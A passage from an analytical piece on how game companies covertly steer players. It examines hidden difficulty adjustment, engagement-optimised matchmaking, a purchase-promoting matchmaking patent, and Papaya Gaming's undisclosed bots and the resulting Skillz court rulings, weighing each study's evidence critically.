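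Aghdaie and colleagues repeatedly discuss hiding difficulty changes from players. They criticise racing games that speed up the player's car when she falls behind, because players notice and may quit. They suggest changing an enemy's health only when players cannot tell, so not when the screen shows it as a number. A game might also secretly let a character jump a little further for someone who mistimes jumps, or let a weapon hit a larger area for someone who aims badly.

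In one passage, the game may show the user a profile of how she plays, for instance that she attempts more challenges than average, and ask whether she agrees. But she "may not be informed" that the information helps to set her difficulty. This goes beyond hiding a change, because she would be correcting her own player model without knowing what it was for.

A company does not necessarily do everything its patent describes. According to GameSpot's *EA Patent On Adaptive Difficulty System Outlines Ways To Keep You Playing*, the company says on its website that it does not use the technology in its *Madden*, *FIFA* or *NHL* sports series or in any of its online games. But the match-three experiment used a closely related system, and four of the five researchers who reported it were also inventors on the patent. The company's statement is consistent with the experiment if "online games" means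 games in which people play each other, or if the company had stopped using the system by the time it wrote the statement.

### An experiment with 330,000 players

Another games company, unnamed in the study, tested easier boards only on people who had been playing little. Julian Runge, who had worked on the 2014 churn model for high spenders, analysed the results with two marketing professors. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) draws on records of 79 million rounds by about 330,000 players.

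The game is a match-three puzzle much like *Candy Crush Saga*. A player who fails a level loses one of five lives, and the game restores one life every half hour. From level 40 onwards, a "gate" every 20 levels makes players wait five days or pay about a dollar's worth of coins, the game's currency, to continue. Coins also buy new lives and "extras", which make a level easier. Everyone starts with 70 coins and can buy more with real money.

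People entered the experiment once they had passed level 20 and had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. The company randomly assigned 41.8% of them to receive easier boards when their play was low, and kept the rest as a control group. Every midnight it counted each person's rounds over the past seven days and set the next day's difficulty. The mildest adjustment raised the chance that neighbouring pieces would match in colour by 20% and the chance of a helpful special piece by 10%. For people who had played five rounds or fewer, the company raised the first chance by up to 100% and the second by 45%. The levels and their goals stayed the same.

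The first day gives the cleanest comparison, because from the second day the difficulty depended partly on how people had responded to the first.

| First day of the experiment | Control group | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed per person | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within seven days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
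| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |

The software made the game noticeably easier for everyone in the group, raising the win rate by 14.1 percentage points, but it raised next-day return by only 2.7 points. Over the following month, people in the easier group played on about one more day than the control group, played about ten more rounds, and reached level 44 on average instead of 42. Ascarza and colleagues put the overall increase in engagement at about 20%.

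### Why easier boards raised spending

The company had expected people to spend more when the game was harder, and its records seemed to support this. Across the first 100 levels, players were more likely to spend money on the harder ones (a correlation of 0.55), but they were also more likely to quit there. The company could not tell from these records what the same people would do on an easier version of the same level.

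In the experiment, players needed less help on easier boards. The share of rounds in which they used an extra fell from 2.29% to 2.04%, and the share in which they spent coins also fell slightly. The chance of a real-money purchase in a given round did not change measurably, but people played more rounds. On the first day, rounds with a real-money purchase rose 21%, from 5.7 to 6.9 per thousand people, close to the 22% increase in rounds played.

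Players waiting at a gate also paid more often to pass it. The share of their rounds with a coin payment rose from 0.55% to 0.63%, and the share with a real-money payment rose from 0.105% to 0.124%, though the real-money result is less certain because such payments are so rare. These figures already account for faster players reaching more gates. Ascarza and colleagues attribute the effect to progress, arguing that someone who has just cleared several levels is keener to continue than someone who has struggled all evening. In their earlier data, too, players who paid at a gate had passed more levels that day than those who did not.

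The company therefore sold slightly less help with the puzzles and more chances to keep playing. Easier boards brought in an estimated seven or eight cents more per person over 30 days, about four-fifths of it from purchases and the rest from advertising. The advertising figure is a rough estimate that assumes one ad every five rounds and income of $7 per thousand ads shown. A few cents per person adds up to a large sum for a company with millions of eligible players.

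This differs from the neutral result at Electronic Arts but does not conflict with it. The two companies ran different systems on different groups, and the unnamed company had gates where it could charge people eager to continue. The results suggest that how much a company earns from easier boards depends heavily on what else it has built into the game.

### Did players return freely, or did a hidden change hold them?

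This experiment can be read favourably. Players won half their rounds instead of just over a third, bought less help, and came back a little more often, and they were free to leave. Those who had failed their current level the most times increased their play more than others did, as one would expect if the easier boards relieved a real frustration.

The unfavourable reading starts from the company's rule, which set the difficulty by how much people had played, not how well. Someone who failed constantly but played every day got no help, while a skilled player back from a fortnight's holiday got very easy boards. Once a person had played 20 rounds in a week, the boards returned to normal. This rule makes much more sense as a way to bring people back than as a way to match the challenge to their skill.

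Suppose Ana and Omar have each played three rounds this week. Ana is stuck on level 37 and has nearly given up. Omar is good at the game but has exams and has decided to play less. The software gives both of them the easiest boards. This helps Ana with the difficulty that was frustrating her, but it makes Omar's games go unusually well, so he finds it harder to stick to his decision. The company counts both cases as successes if Ana and Omar play more.

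Neither of them would be likely to find out. Ascarza and colleagues describe the change as a "behind the scenes" adjustment and say it has an advantage over discounts and notifications because it does not interrupt play. The main text of their article does not mention telling players or asking for their consent. Players may still have been told or asked, perhaps through general language about such tests in the game's terms of service. But if they did not know about the adjustment, the system was covert steering.

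We can't tell from the data which reading fits more people, because the researchers measured play, progress and spending but not enjoyment or regret. A company's choice of whom to help next would reveal more about its aim. Frustrated players responded by playing more, but they brought in the least additional revenue of the groups that Ascarza and colleagues compared. People who had spent money before level 20 brought in more than twice the average, and 94% of that came from purchases. The article presents such differences as a chance for companies to target the adjustment better. A company that wanted to relieve frustration would help people like Ana first, while one that wanted revenue would start with the spenders, whether or not they were stuck.

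The experiment also does not show what happens when the help ends. Players who have won half their rounds on easy boards may have learned less than they think, and Ascarza and colleagues ask whether the intervention could make it harder for players to develop skill and hurt their later performance. The company did not try easier boards on people who were already playing a lot, who might have found them dull. The experiment also had no third group that received the same boards with a plain explanation, so it cannot show how much of the effect depended on players not knowing about the change.

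## Choosing opponents: matchmaking for fairness or for engagement

A puzzle company can give Ana an easier board without making anyone else's harder. In a two-player game, one player's win is the other's loss, so a company can help someone on a losing streak only by finding them an opponent they can beat. The software that pairs players, known in the industry as a matchmaker, therefore also strongly influences who loses.

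### Pairing players of similar skill

Most matchmakers try to make matches even. Skill-based matchmaking pairs players of similar estimated skill, using ratings such as Elo or Glicko, on the assumption that people prefer a contest either side could win. Matchmakers rarely consider skill alone, because players also want a good connection and a short wait.

Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024), a set of technical papers from the publisher of the military shooter *Call of Duty*, explains how these aims compete. Every five seconds, the software tries to form matches from everyone who is waiting. It gives priority to connection quality, then to waiting time. It expresses skill as a percentile, so a player at 0.6 is better than 60% of the population. At first it accepts only opponents close to the player's own percentile, but this range widens as the player waits, and faster than the limits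 on connection quality do. Once a match is full, the software splits the players into two teams so that the difference in total skill is as small as possible. One strong player can still make the match uneven. If eleven players are exactly average and the twelfth is at the 80th percentile, the twelfth player's team wins more than 70% of the time.

Players still have losing streaks when matches are even. If every match were a coin toss, about 3% of players would lose their next five matches, and another 3% would win all five.

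### Pairing players to reduce churn

Chen and colleagues at Electronic Arts doubted that evenly matched opponents are always best for keeping people in a game. In one of the company's games, they measured how often players stayed away for seven days after a match, grouped by the players' last three results.

| Last three results, latest last | Stayed away for seven days |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | about 2.7% |
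| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Among players who had lost two matches in a row, those who won the next one were 2.4 percentage points less likely to leave than those who lost it. Among players who had won two in a row, the difference was 1.2 points. On these figures, a win reduces the chance of leaving twice as much for a player on a losing streak as for one on a winning streak.

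Engagement-optimised matchmaking (EOMM) makes use of this difference by pairing players so as to minimise their total predicted churn. For any two players who are waiting, A and B, the software first uses their skill ratings to predict the result. It then uses the churn model to predict how likely each of them is to leave after each possible result. Leaving out draws, which add a third term of the same kind, the summed risk for the pair is:

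summed risk = P(A wins) × (A's risk after a win + B's risk after a loss) + P(B wins) × (A's risk after a loss + B's risk after a win)

The software calculates this for every possible pair. It then looks for the set of pairs that uses every player exactly once and has the lowest total:

best pairing = the pairing M that minimises Σ [c(i, j) + c(j, i)] over all pairs (i, j) in M

Here c(i, j) is the risk that player i leaves after being matched with player j. If we draw each player as a dot and label a line between every two dots with the sum of the two players' risks, the task is to pick lines so that each dot has exactly one and the total risk is as low as possible. Mathematicians call the solution a minimum-weight perfect matching. There are only three ways to pair four players, but the number of ways to pair 100 players has 79 digits. Known algorithms find the best pairing without trying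 them all.

### A worked example

Suppose four people are waiting. Lena and Raj have each lost their last two matches, and Mia and Tom have each won their last two. Lena and Raj are equally good, and so are Mia and Tom, but Lena and Raj are much the better players. They lost because they met even stronger opponents, and they would be sure to beat Mia or Tom. Ignoring draws, the churn figures above give these totals:

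| Pairing | Result | Summed churn risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lena against Raj, Mia against Tom | Either player may win each match | (2.7 + 5.1) + (3.7 + 4.9) = 16.4 points |
| Lena against Mia, Raj against Tom | Lena and Raj win | (2.7 + 4.9) + (2.7 + 4.9) = 15.2 points |

Skill-based matchmaking would choose the first pairing and EOMM the second. Both produce two winners and two losers. The second has a lower total risk of players quitting only because the software assigns the defeats to those who are less likely to leave over them.

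The average risk per player falls from 4.1% to 3.8%, so three more players in a thousand return within the week. Mia and Tom are worse off, because each had an even chance of winning under the first pairing and has none under the second. They would see nothing on the screen to indicate this, and would probably conclude that they had met a better player, which is true but doesn't explain why they were paired with that player.

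The second pairing would still be better for the company, with a total of 15.8, if Lena and Raj each had only a 76% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of 200 Elo points. But if Mia and Tom were the stronger players and sure to win, pairing them with Lena and Raj would total 17.6, and EOMM would choose the even matches. In this example, EOMM departs from fairness only when a player on a losing streak is likely to beat the available opponent.

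### What the churn figures leave out

The churn figures come from ordinary play, without a control group. Players who have lost three matches in a row may be tired, new to the game, or already fed up with it, and some would have left even after a win. The more complex churn model that Chen and colleagues trained has the same weakness.

The model represents the result of the coming match only as a win, loss or draw, so it doesn't distinguish a narrow defeat from a humiliating one. EOMM may therefore set up lopsided games without accounting for any harm the imbalance causes. Activision has found that very wide winning margins are associated with lower "fun" scores in its player surveys.

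According to Chen and colleagues, even matches would be best for retaining players if each player's risk of leaving depended only on the next result, and if two players who drew had a lower combined risk than a winner and a loser. A company would then want as many draws as possible, and it could get them by pairing players of equal skill. But in the game the researchers studied, about 20% of matches ended in a draw regardless of the skill gap, so pairing equals would not have produced more draws.

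### The simulation

Chen and colleagues tested EOMM on simulated players. They used the match records behind their churn model to give these players realistic skills and histories. In each round, the software paired everyone in a waiting pool, drew the match results at random using the skill model, and then drew who would leave using the churn model. As before, leaving meant staying away for eight hours. They ran 10,000 rounds for each pool size.

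| Players waiting | Kept by skill matching | Kept by EOMM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.52 | 51.90 | −1.2% |
| 200 | 103.96 | 104.24 | +0.3% |
| 300 | 156.05 | 157.50 | +0.9% |
| 400 | 207.43 | 209.37 | +0.9% |
| 500 | 259.24 | 261.19 | +0.8% |

The paper reports that EOMM kept 0.7% more players per round on average. That average leaves out the 100-player pool, where EOMM did worse than skill matching. Including that pool lowers the average to about 0.3%.

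The simulated players behaved exactly as the skill and churn models predicted, and EOMM relied on the same two models, so the simulation could not show whether real people behave that way. The shared models also make the result for 100 players hard to explain, because a method that minimises predicted churn should not do worse on average when the predictions are correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that chance matters more in a small pool and that the software has fewer opponents to choose from, but the shortfall was statistically significant by their own test.

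They also argue that the benefit compounds, so a gain of 0.7% per match would keep 15% more players over 20 matches in eight hours. But only about 52% of the simulated players continued after each match. If that rate held, about two players in a million would remain after 20 matches, and a 15% gain would add less than one more per million.

### Planning several matches ahead

EOMM considers only the next match. Mia's winning streak ends when she loses to Lena, and after another defeat she will be the one who needs a win. In *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) worked out how a company should match players if it takes such later effects into account.

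Their simplest model has two skill levels. A strong player always beats a weak one, players of the same level each win half the time, and anyone who loses twice in a row leaves for good. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei's *Online Appendix* shows that if the company always pairs players of equal skill, a player who won their last match will stay for an average of five more rounds, and one who lost will stay for three.

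Now suppose the company arranges one uneven match, between a strong player who has just lost and a weak player who has just won, and pairs equals from then on. The strong player wins, so neither quits. Having just won, the strong player can expect five more rounds, while the weak player, having just lost, can expect three.

| | Expected rounds if the company always pairs equals | Expected rounds with one uneven match first |
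|---|---|---|
| Strong player, one loss from leaving | 3 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Weak player, not at risk | 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Total | 8 | 10 |

The company gains two rounds of play, but the weak player can expect one round fewer than before. The best policy in this model arranges as many such matches as it can. When there are too many weak players, it also pairs strong players with weak ones who are themselves one loss from leaving. The strong player always wins, so those weak players leave.

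The researchers next used 5.4 million matches from the chess website Lichess to estimate how wins and losses affected whether players left. The final version of *Matchmaking Strategies*, published in *Management Science*, reports that the best policy would increase engagement by 4% to 6% over skill matching. This figure was calculated from past records, since Lichess did not try the policy on its users. In *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, co-author Xiao Lei comments that "fairness and engagement are not always the same thing". The release also mentions gains of up to 50%, but these arise only under certain theoretical conditions.

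The result holds up reasonably well under different assumptions. With three other mixes of strong and weak players, the best policy gained between 3.2% and 6.9%. Random pairing did worse than skill matching in all three, by 1.5% to 7.8%, whereas the two were almost level in the Electronic Arts simulation. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei also prove that the total benefit of any policy is finite, so it cannot keep compounding as the Electronic Arts paper supposed.

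In the model, two controversial practices can have benefits. The first is "pay-to-win", where players can buy an advantage over others. This can raise total engagement when most players are weak, because the purchases change the mix of skill, and in some cases even weak players who pay nothing are better off. The second is the use of software opponents, or bots, which can take losses that people would otherwise take. Better matchmaking reduces the need for bots, but it is uncertain by how much. Compared with skill matching, the best policy could cut the percentage of bots by 15% according to the 2022 summary, and by 3% according to the final version.

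### Records from a live game

*Match experiences affect interest* analyses 42 days of server records from the online board game *Everybody's Marble*, covering about six million matches and more than 262,000 players. The study used two-way fixed effects, which in effect compares players with themselves at different times and adjusts for days on which everybody played more or less. This removes lasting differences between players, such as general keenness, but not day-to-day changes in a player's mood.

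Players were more likely to leave after meeting much stronger opponents. Weaker opponents reduced churn more than evenly matched ones did, which supports the central idea of EOMM. However, frequent wins were associated with more churn, and the effect of consecutive losses depended on the player's level, so a company could not keep players simply by handing out easy wins. It also could not give every player weaker opponents, because whenever one player meets a weaker opponent, that opponent meets a stronger one.

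### Activision's experiment on half of North America

In early 2024, Activision ran a live experiment in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*. It loosened the limits on skill differences within a match for half of the game's North American players and kept the usual limits for the other half as a control. The company did not tell players about the experiment, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024). That headline overstates the change, because the matchmaker still used skill for both groups.

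After a month, Activision divided the players into ten equal groups by skill and compared each group with the control group.

| Measure | Effect of looser skill matching |
|---|---|
| Returned within 14 days | Down in the lower nine groups, up in the top group |
| Quit during a match | Up for 80% of players, clearly down only for the top 10% |
| Very one-sided team matches | Up for every group |
| Kills per minute | Down for the weakest 20–30%, up for the top 10%, little changed for the rest |

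The first result means that the groups containing 90% of players had lower rates of return, not that 90% of players quit. Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 players in a group would normally come back, and 792 did so during the test. All 1,000 would count towards the 90%, although only eight fewer had come back. Activision concedes that the effect "may appear small".

Activision argues that the loss of players would grow, because if the weakest players leave, those just above them become the weakest and start to lose more, until only experts remain. It predicts that removing skill from matchmaking altogether would shrink the player population within months. The mechanism is plausible, but a one-month test that only loosened the limits on skill differences cannot confirm the prediction. Friends in different halves of the experiment could also play together, which blurs the comparison between the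 halves. Activision acknowledges this problem for tests of this kind.

Other tests had similar results. When the company loosened matching for everyone except the weakest quarter, player numbers fell within two weeks. When it tightened matching in *Modern Warfare III*, quitting during matches fell for 90% of players, but the best players had a worse time. The company did not adopt the change.

This is much better evidence than a simulation, and it favours skill matching. But Activision argues for even matches largely on the grounds that they keep people playing. If uneven matches had kept more people playing, the same reasoning would have favoured them. Activision does connect its measures to enjoyment, which most of the difficulty experiments did not do. It reports that players who quit matches less often also tend to report more fun in surveys.

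Activision's experiment does not refute EOMM either, because it compared tighter with looser skill matching and did not test a system that gives wins to players who are about to leave. The Lichess calculations rank the engagement-maximising policy above skill matching, and skill matching above random pairing. The *Call of Duty* tests support ranking skill matching above random pairing. The case for ranking the engagement-maximising policy above skill matching rests on calculations and on observational records such as those from *Everybody's Marble*.

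### Matching players to sell them things

Chen and colleagues at Electronic Arts note that, instead of minimizing churn, a company could tune EOMM for playing time "or even spending". Activision had already applied in May 2015 for a patent on matchmaking that encourages purchases. It received the patent in October 2017.

The patent describes a "microtransaction engine" (a microtransaction is a small purchase inside a game). According to *Activision patents matchmaking tech that can push players to buy upgrades* (Wawro, 2017), the software could pick an item the company wants to promote, find expert players who use it, and match them with players who do not own it. For example, a beginner who admires snipers might be matched with a highly skilled sniper and then buy the same rifle.

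The software could also influence players after they buy something. Gwaltney (2017), in *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking*, quotes a passage from the patent in which the software places someone who has bought a weapon in a match where that weapon is highly effective, "giving the player an impression" that it was a good purchase. This is a clearer case of covert steering than anything in the EOMM paper. The buyer would judge the weapon's worth by a match the company had chosen to suit it. The patent's stated aim is to encourage further purchases.

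Activision told both reporters that a research team working independently of its game studios had filed an "exploratory" patent, and that the method "has not been implemented in-game". Gwaltney also reports that the community director of Bungie, the studio that made *Destiny*, said the function was not in that game. The patent is consistent with these statements, but it shows that people at a major publisher worked out the method in detail and thought it worth protecting.

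### Who uses engagement-optimised matchmaking?

Electronic Arts has matchmaking patents. One, granted in April 2020, covers choosing players for a match by criteria that include skill, style of play, waiting time and predicted retention, according to Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent No. 10,610,786*. Another, by Xue, Zaman and colleagues, covers matchmaking plans that increase retention, and its five inventors are all among the EOMM paper's seven authors. *Level Up*, by outside researchers, used a large games company's records of 1,309 players over 29 months to work out how matching could make people play as much as possible.

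EA denies using EOMM in *Apex Legends*, a shooter in which 60 people compete in small squads. *Apex Legends Matchmaking Update* (2023), written by the matchmaking team at EA's studio Respawn, says the software looks only for the fairest matches it can make in a reasonable time, and does not deliberately give players harder matches when they are winning or easier ones when they are losing. In *Let's talk about Apex Legends Matchmaking*, a later question-and-answer session published by the community manager EA_Mako, a developer repeated the denial: "no Apex does not use EOMM".

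The 2023 article also explains that retention matters to the studio because nobody can measure fun directly. If more players return after a change to the matchmaker, the team concludes that the change was probably an improvement. This is compatible with the denial. If a studio tries ten ways of making fair matches and keeps the one that brings the most people back, retention has influenced the rules, but no player's losing streak determines whom they meet next. EOMM, by contrast, uses each player's predicted risk of leaving to choose their opponent.

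Players would find it hard to tell matchmaking for fairness from matchmaking for engagement. Under ordinary skill matching, a long losing streak lowers a player's rating, so their next opponents are weaker. To the player, this looks just like matchmaking designed to keep them from quitting. In the question-and-answer session, one player blamed EOMM for moving them to stronger opponents after a good game, but any skill rating would do the same.

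One of the developer's reasons for not using EOMM is that it would be very difficult with 60 players, some alone and some in squads. That is true of the exact method, because the published algorithm pairs individuals and does not extend directly to larger groups, but a company could still use a rougher version. Activision's matchmaker can't check every possible group either, since 300 waiting players could form more than 800 billion billion matches of 12. Instead, it combines location, skill and type of controller into a single measure of distance and considers the nearest candidates. A company could add predicted churn to a measure like that.

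The argument from difficulty also does not apply to one-against-one games, such as the unnamed Electronic Arts title behind the EOMM data. The *Apex Legends* statements do not cover that game, and the company's earlier denial about its sports series concerned a patent on adjusting difficulty. These documents therefore neither confirm nor rebut players' suspicions about such games. The papers and patents show that companies have designed matchmakers to reduce churn and sell items, and Activision's experiment shows that a publisher can change the opponents of half a continent's players for a month without telling them. None of them shows a commercial game choosing opponents based on a player's predicted churn or spending.

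## Software opponents presented as people

A company can use bots to give Lena a win without making another customer lose, and it can create as many bots as it needs.

Companies most often use bots to shorten queues. A new or quiet game may have too few people online late at night to fill a match, so bots take the empty places. Bots also give beginners an opponent they can beat. Because the company decides how well a bot plays, it can strongly influence who wins.

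In a shooter or a racing game, a bot has to play in the same world as everyone else, where a suspicious person can watch it. A fake opponent can be much simpler in many mobile tournaments. In a solitaire tournament, for example, all entrants play the same deck alone, and the highest score wins. Nobody sees anyone else's moves, so a name, a picture and a score can stand in for an opponent.

Suppose Ana scores 4,200 in a five-player solitaire tournament, and the other four players are bots. If the software sets their scores after she finishes, it can give her any rank, however well she plays. Four lower scores would put her first, while two lower and two higher would put her third.

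### How Papaya ran its tournaments

Papaya Gaming, an Israeli company, makes *Solitaire Cash*, *Bingo Cash* and other mobile games in which people pay to enter tournaments for cash prizes. It entered this market in 2019, competing with Skillz, which had run such contests since 2012. A newcomer needs many players to offer quick matches, but it struggles to attract players without quick matches. Papaya used bots to make up for the shortage of players from 2019 until at least November 2023, which it did not dispute when Skillz sued.

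In *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd*, federal judge Denise Cote (2025) describes two kinds of bot. "Liquidity" bots filled empty places so that tournaments ended quickly and players could, in the words of a Papaya document, "use their winnings to enter additional tournaments". "Tailored" bots fixed the result for one chosen player, whose opponents were all bots. Papaya's stated purpose was "to guarantee a specific outcome (win/lose/specific rank)".

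Tushnet's *False advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award* (2026) quotes at length a later ruling in which Judge Cote gave the scale of Papaya's bot use. The bots were scores assigned by Papaya's algorithms, not artificially intelligent players, and they had usernames and profiles that made them look like customers.

| Papaya's tournaments, 2021–2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| All tournaments | 2.6 billion |
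| Tournaments with tailored bots | over 630 million (about 24%) |
| Human players | about 11 million |
| Bots | over 13 million |
| People who played at least one tournament designed for them to lose | over half |
| People who played at least one tournament designed for them to win | over 7.3 million (about two-thirds) |

A player on a losing streak could receive a win to encourage them to enter more tournaments. Engagement-optimised matchmaking has the same aim, but the Electronic Arts researchers tested it only on simulated players, while Papaya sold fixed results to millions of people. Cote describes wins prompted by losing streaks but does not mention a churn model.

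### Why the company had a stake in the result

Papaya told players that it had "no vested interest" in who won. That would be true of an ordinary tournament. If five people each pay $5 to enter and the winner takes $20, the company keeps $5 whoever wins.

If four of the five players are bots, the company collects only Ana's $5. If she wins, it pays out $20 and loses $15 on the tournament. If she loses, it pays no prize and gains her $5, although she will leave if she loses every time.

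Her average losses can be the same as in the ordinary tournament. If she enters five such tournaments and wins one, the company takes $25 and pays out $20, keeping the same $5 from five entries. But it can now choose when she wins, for instance just as she is about to give up.

Papaya's witness testified in its defence that the company made less money in sessions with bots because bots pay no entry fees. Its experts reported that human players received more prize money in total because of the bots. Even if both statements are correct, the company still chose who won and used those results to sell more entries. By Cote's account, customers also received only about $2 billion of the $6.7 billion in prizes that Papaya said it had awarded.

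### What Papaya told players who asked

On its app store pages, Papaya promised a "totally fair and skill-based" game against other players of the same skill level. When customers asked between 2021 and 2023 whether their opponents were real, the company told them more than 200 times that "we do not use bots", according to Cote. It closed the accounts of two players who had voiced suspicions, one of whom, a co-founder wrote, "smells like trouble". It also removed posts about bots from its Facebook group.

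The complaints also helped Papaya make its bots harder to recognize. As more players noticed the bots, executives altered the profiles to look more human. One employee wrote that the bots should win by margins that were "smaller and less obvious to our players". A company that measures its players can also measure their suspicion, and can reduce it while continuing the practice that caused it.

Papaya's witness called the denials "an unfortunate mistake" by an outside customer-support firm. Papaya's executives declined to answer questions under oath, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. In a later interview, reported in Hebrew in Weisberg's *Papaya Gaming's Founder Fights for the Empire* (2026), co-founder and chief executive Oriel Bachar said, "We did not operate in the dark," and defended using non-human players as a common industry tactic.

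Skillz's expert surveyed 400 people who had played such games about whether they assumed their opponents were people. After watching a Papaya advertisement, 45.8% thought that all the players were human, and after reading a description assembled from Papaya's own statements, 60% did. The rest did not, which gives some support to Papaya's argument that customers expect bots.

In a second survey, of 500 people, the expert asked half the respondents whether they would stop playing if they learned that some opponents were bots, and 66.8% said they probably would. But 54.8%, only 12 percentage points fewer, also said they would probably stop if they had to wait an hour for their results, so people evidently say rather readily in surveys that they would quit. A lawyers' commentary, dwo.co.il's *Skillz v. Papaya*, cites only the figure for bots. Papaya's behaviour is better evidence that players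 cared, since the company had little reason to go to such trouble over something they would have accepted.

### The verdict, the money and the missing notice

Skillz sued Papaya in March 2024 under a New York consumer law and the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue competitors over false advertising. On April 23, 2026, a jury awarded Skillz $420 million, which Perkins Coie's *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming* calls the largest award in the Act's history. In July, Cote instead ordered Papaya to hand over $719 million in unjust profits, plus about $10.1 million in legal fees. She refused Skillz's requests to double the profits or triple the damages.

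Covert steering is not a legal category, but the evidence fully fits the term because Papaya hid both its bots and their purpose.

Papaya argued that damages should be based on what would have happened if it had kept its bots but dropped the false statements. Cote answered that Papaya could not have used bots openly, because payment companies would not have served it and customers would not have wanted to play against bots. By the time Papaya switched the bots off, though, it had enough real customers to manage without them. Its own expert testified that the number of tournaments fell by only 20%.

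Tushnet also reports that Cote refused to ban bots, because the case was about false advertising and not about bots as such. Cote also rejected a notice that would have told every player, for six months, that Papaya had used bots and denied it. She was not convinced that many current players had seen the old advertising, and thought the notice would promote Skillz and burden its readers.

The award therefore goes to a competitor, and Papaya may never tell the people who paid to enter fixed tournaments about it. Three days after the verdict, Bachar (2026) told customers in *To Our Players* that "fairness and skill are at the center of our platform". He mentioned litigation with a competitor but not bots.

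Skillz may not collect the full sum either. Papaya is preparing an appeal to the federal appeals court in New York, according to CTech's *Papaya Gaming wins U.S. bankruptcy protection after $719 million ruling* (2026). CTech separately reported that Papaya has also sought protection from its creditors in Israel, where it listed about $754 million in liabilities and $151 million in cash. In August, a Tel Aviv court refused to let creditors vote on a plan to repay the debt from six and a half years of future profits, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Israeli court rejects Papaya Gaming debt plan to repay Skillz*.

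In October, a US bankruptcy court barred Papaya from moving money out of its American accounts, except for certain routine payments. Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026) reports the court's finding that Papaya had sent more than $70 million to Israel in the months before the trial without telling the New York court. The Tel Aviv court discussed a new repayment plan on November 17. Skillz opposes the plan, and the judge told it to propose a concrete alternative, according to Shafir's *A Hen That Lays Golden Eggs* (2026), a report in Hebrew.

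### Skillz's own matchmaker, and AviaGames

Papaya sued Skillz in return, over its promise to customers of "REAL PLAYERS of equal skill". In a November 2025 opinion on that claim, Cote describes a Skillz tool called the Determined Outcome Matcher. According to an internal document, the tool acts when a "user's win rate is out of band". The name suggests that Skillz used real opponents to push people's results back towards a target, which would be a milder version of what Papaya did with made-up scores. Papaya's expert estimated that the tool earned Skillz an extra $37 million between 2020 and 2024.

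Cote dismissed the claim because Papaya had not shown that Skillz's statements harmed it, so she did not need to decide whether they were false. Lawsuits between competitors can force companies to disclose internal documents that no player could obtain, but they end once the court decides who lost business.

Skillz had earlier sued AviaGames, the company that forecasts its players' spending over 60 days, and won nearly $43 million for patent infringement before the two settled. According to *Skillz CEO says company isn't done fighting bots in mobile gaming*, Skillz's chief executive said evidence in the case showed AviaGames calling bots "cucumbers" and "guides". This claim comes from a competitor, and the patent verdict does not establish that AviaGames deceived its players.

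### Unlabelled bots in PUBG

In 2020, the developers of *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, a shooter in which dozens of people fight to be the last alive, began adding bots to some matches because beginners kept meeting experts, dying early and leaving. The developers said openly that the bots were there to help weaker players. According to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends*, players knew that some opponents were software but not which ones, and they could still choose modes with only human players.

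*Interlopers or Catalysts?*, by Yang, Wang and Qiu, measures what happened next. The researchers followed 3,798 players from December 2019 to August 2020. They compared those who had met bots with those who had played only against people, using two-way fixed effects as in the *Everybody's Marble* study. George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* gives the main results:

| Weekly play | Increase among players who met bots |
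|---|---|
| Games played | 16.7% |
| Time played | 49.3% |
| Games played with friends | 8.8% |
| Time played with friends | 27.7% |

Players were not randomly assigned to meet bots. A person who becomes keener on the game plays more matches and so is more likely to meet bots, which means some of the increase may have begun before those encounters. The percentages are also approximate. They appear to be regression coefficients on logarithms, read directly as percentages. The *Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"* report a coefficient of 0.496 for playing time in nearly the same sample, which would be a 64% rise if converted exactly.

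Yang, Wang and Qiu attribute the effect to self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed. The bots were poor shots. They eliminated opponents from an average of 2.7 virtual metres, a shorter distance than 92.5% of the players had averaged before the bots were introduced. The researchers argue that because the bots seemed human, players took their victories as a sign that they were improving. The effects were stronger among novices, as one would expect if this explanation were right. Waiting times did not change significantly, so shorter queues are an unlikely cause.

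The study's weak point is its measure of self-efficacy, the distance from which players eliminated opponents. That distance reflects shooting skill rather than players' beliefs about themselves.

The researchers also interviewed ten players. One said, "Usually, I cannot tell AI players from human players." Another could not pick out the bots during a match but could identify them afterwards in the game's records. Both knew that those matches included bots, and both said that playing against bots built their confidence. The interviews suggest that telling players in general terms that bots are present need not remove this benefit, though ten people who had kept playing are a small and favourable sample. Yang thinks a win feels less valuable if the opponent is obviously artificial. That may be right, but the study had no group that faced labelled bots.

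### When better bots drive players away

A study in MIS Quarterly found that people played a multiplayer racing game less, and raced worse, after it replaced opponents that followed fixed rules with AI-powered ones. The study compared matched groups of players before and after the change. The new opponents made the game more immersive, which encouraged people to play, but also more competitive, which discouraged them. Highly skilled and competitive players coped better.

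People played most when their opponents were about as good as they were. Engagement rose with the share of AI opponents up to a point and then fell. Unlike the PUBG comparison, this one was between two kinds of software, but the results are compatible if the bots' difficulty matters most.

### What separates Papaya from PUBG

Papaya and the makers of PUBG both left players unsure which opponents were software, and both probably got more play as a result. The most obvious difference is that Papaya's customers lost entry fees in contests that no amount of skill could have won, while somebody who loses to a PUBG bot loses a few minutes. Perkins Coie adds that hidden bots may turn a legal game of skill into illegal gambling, because players are staking money on something outside their control. But a free game that faked its results would still mislead players about how good they were.

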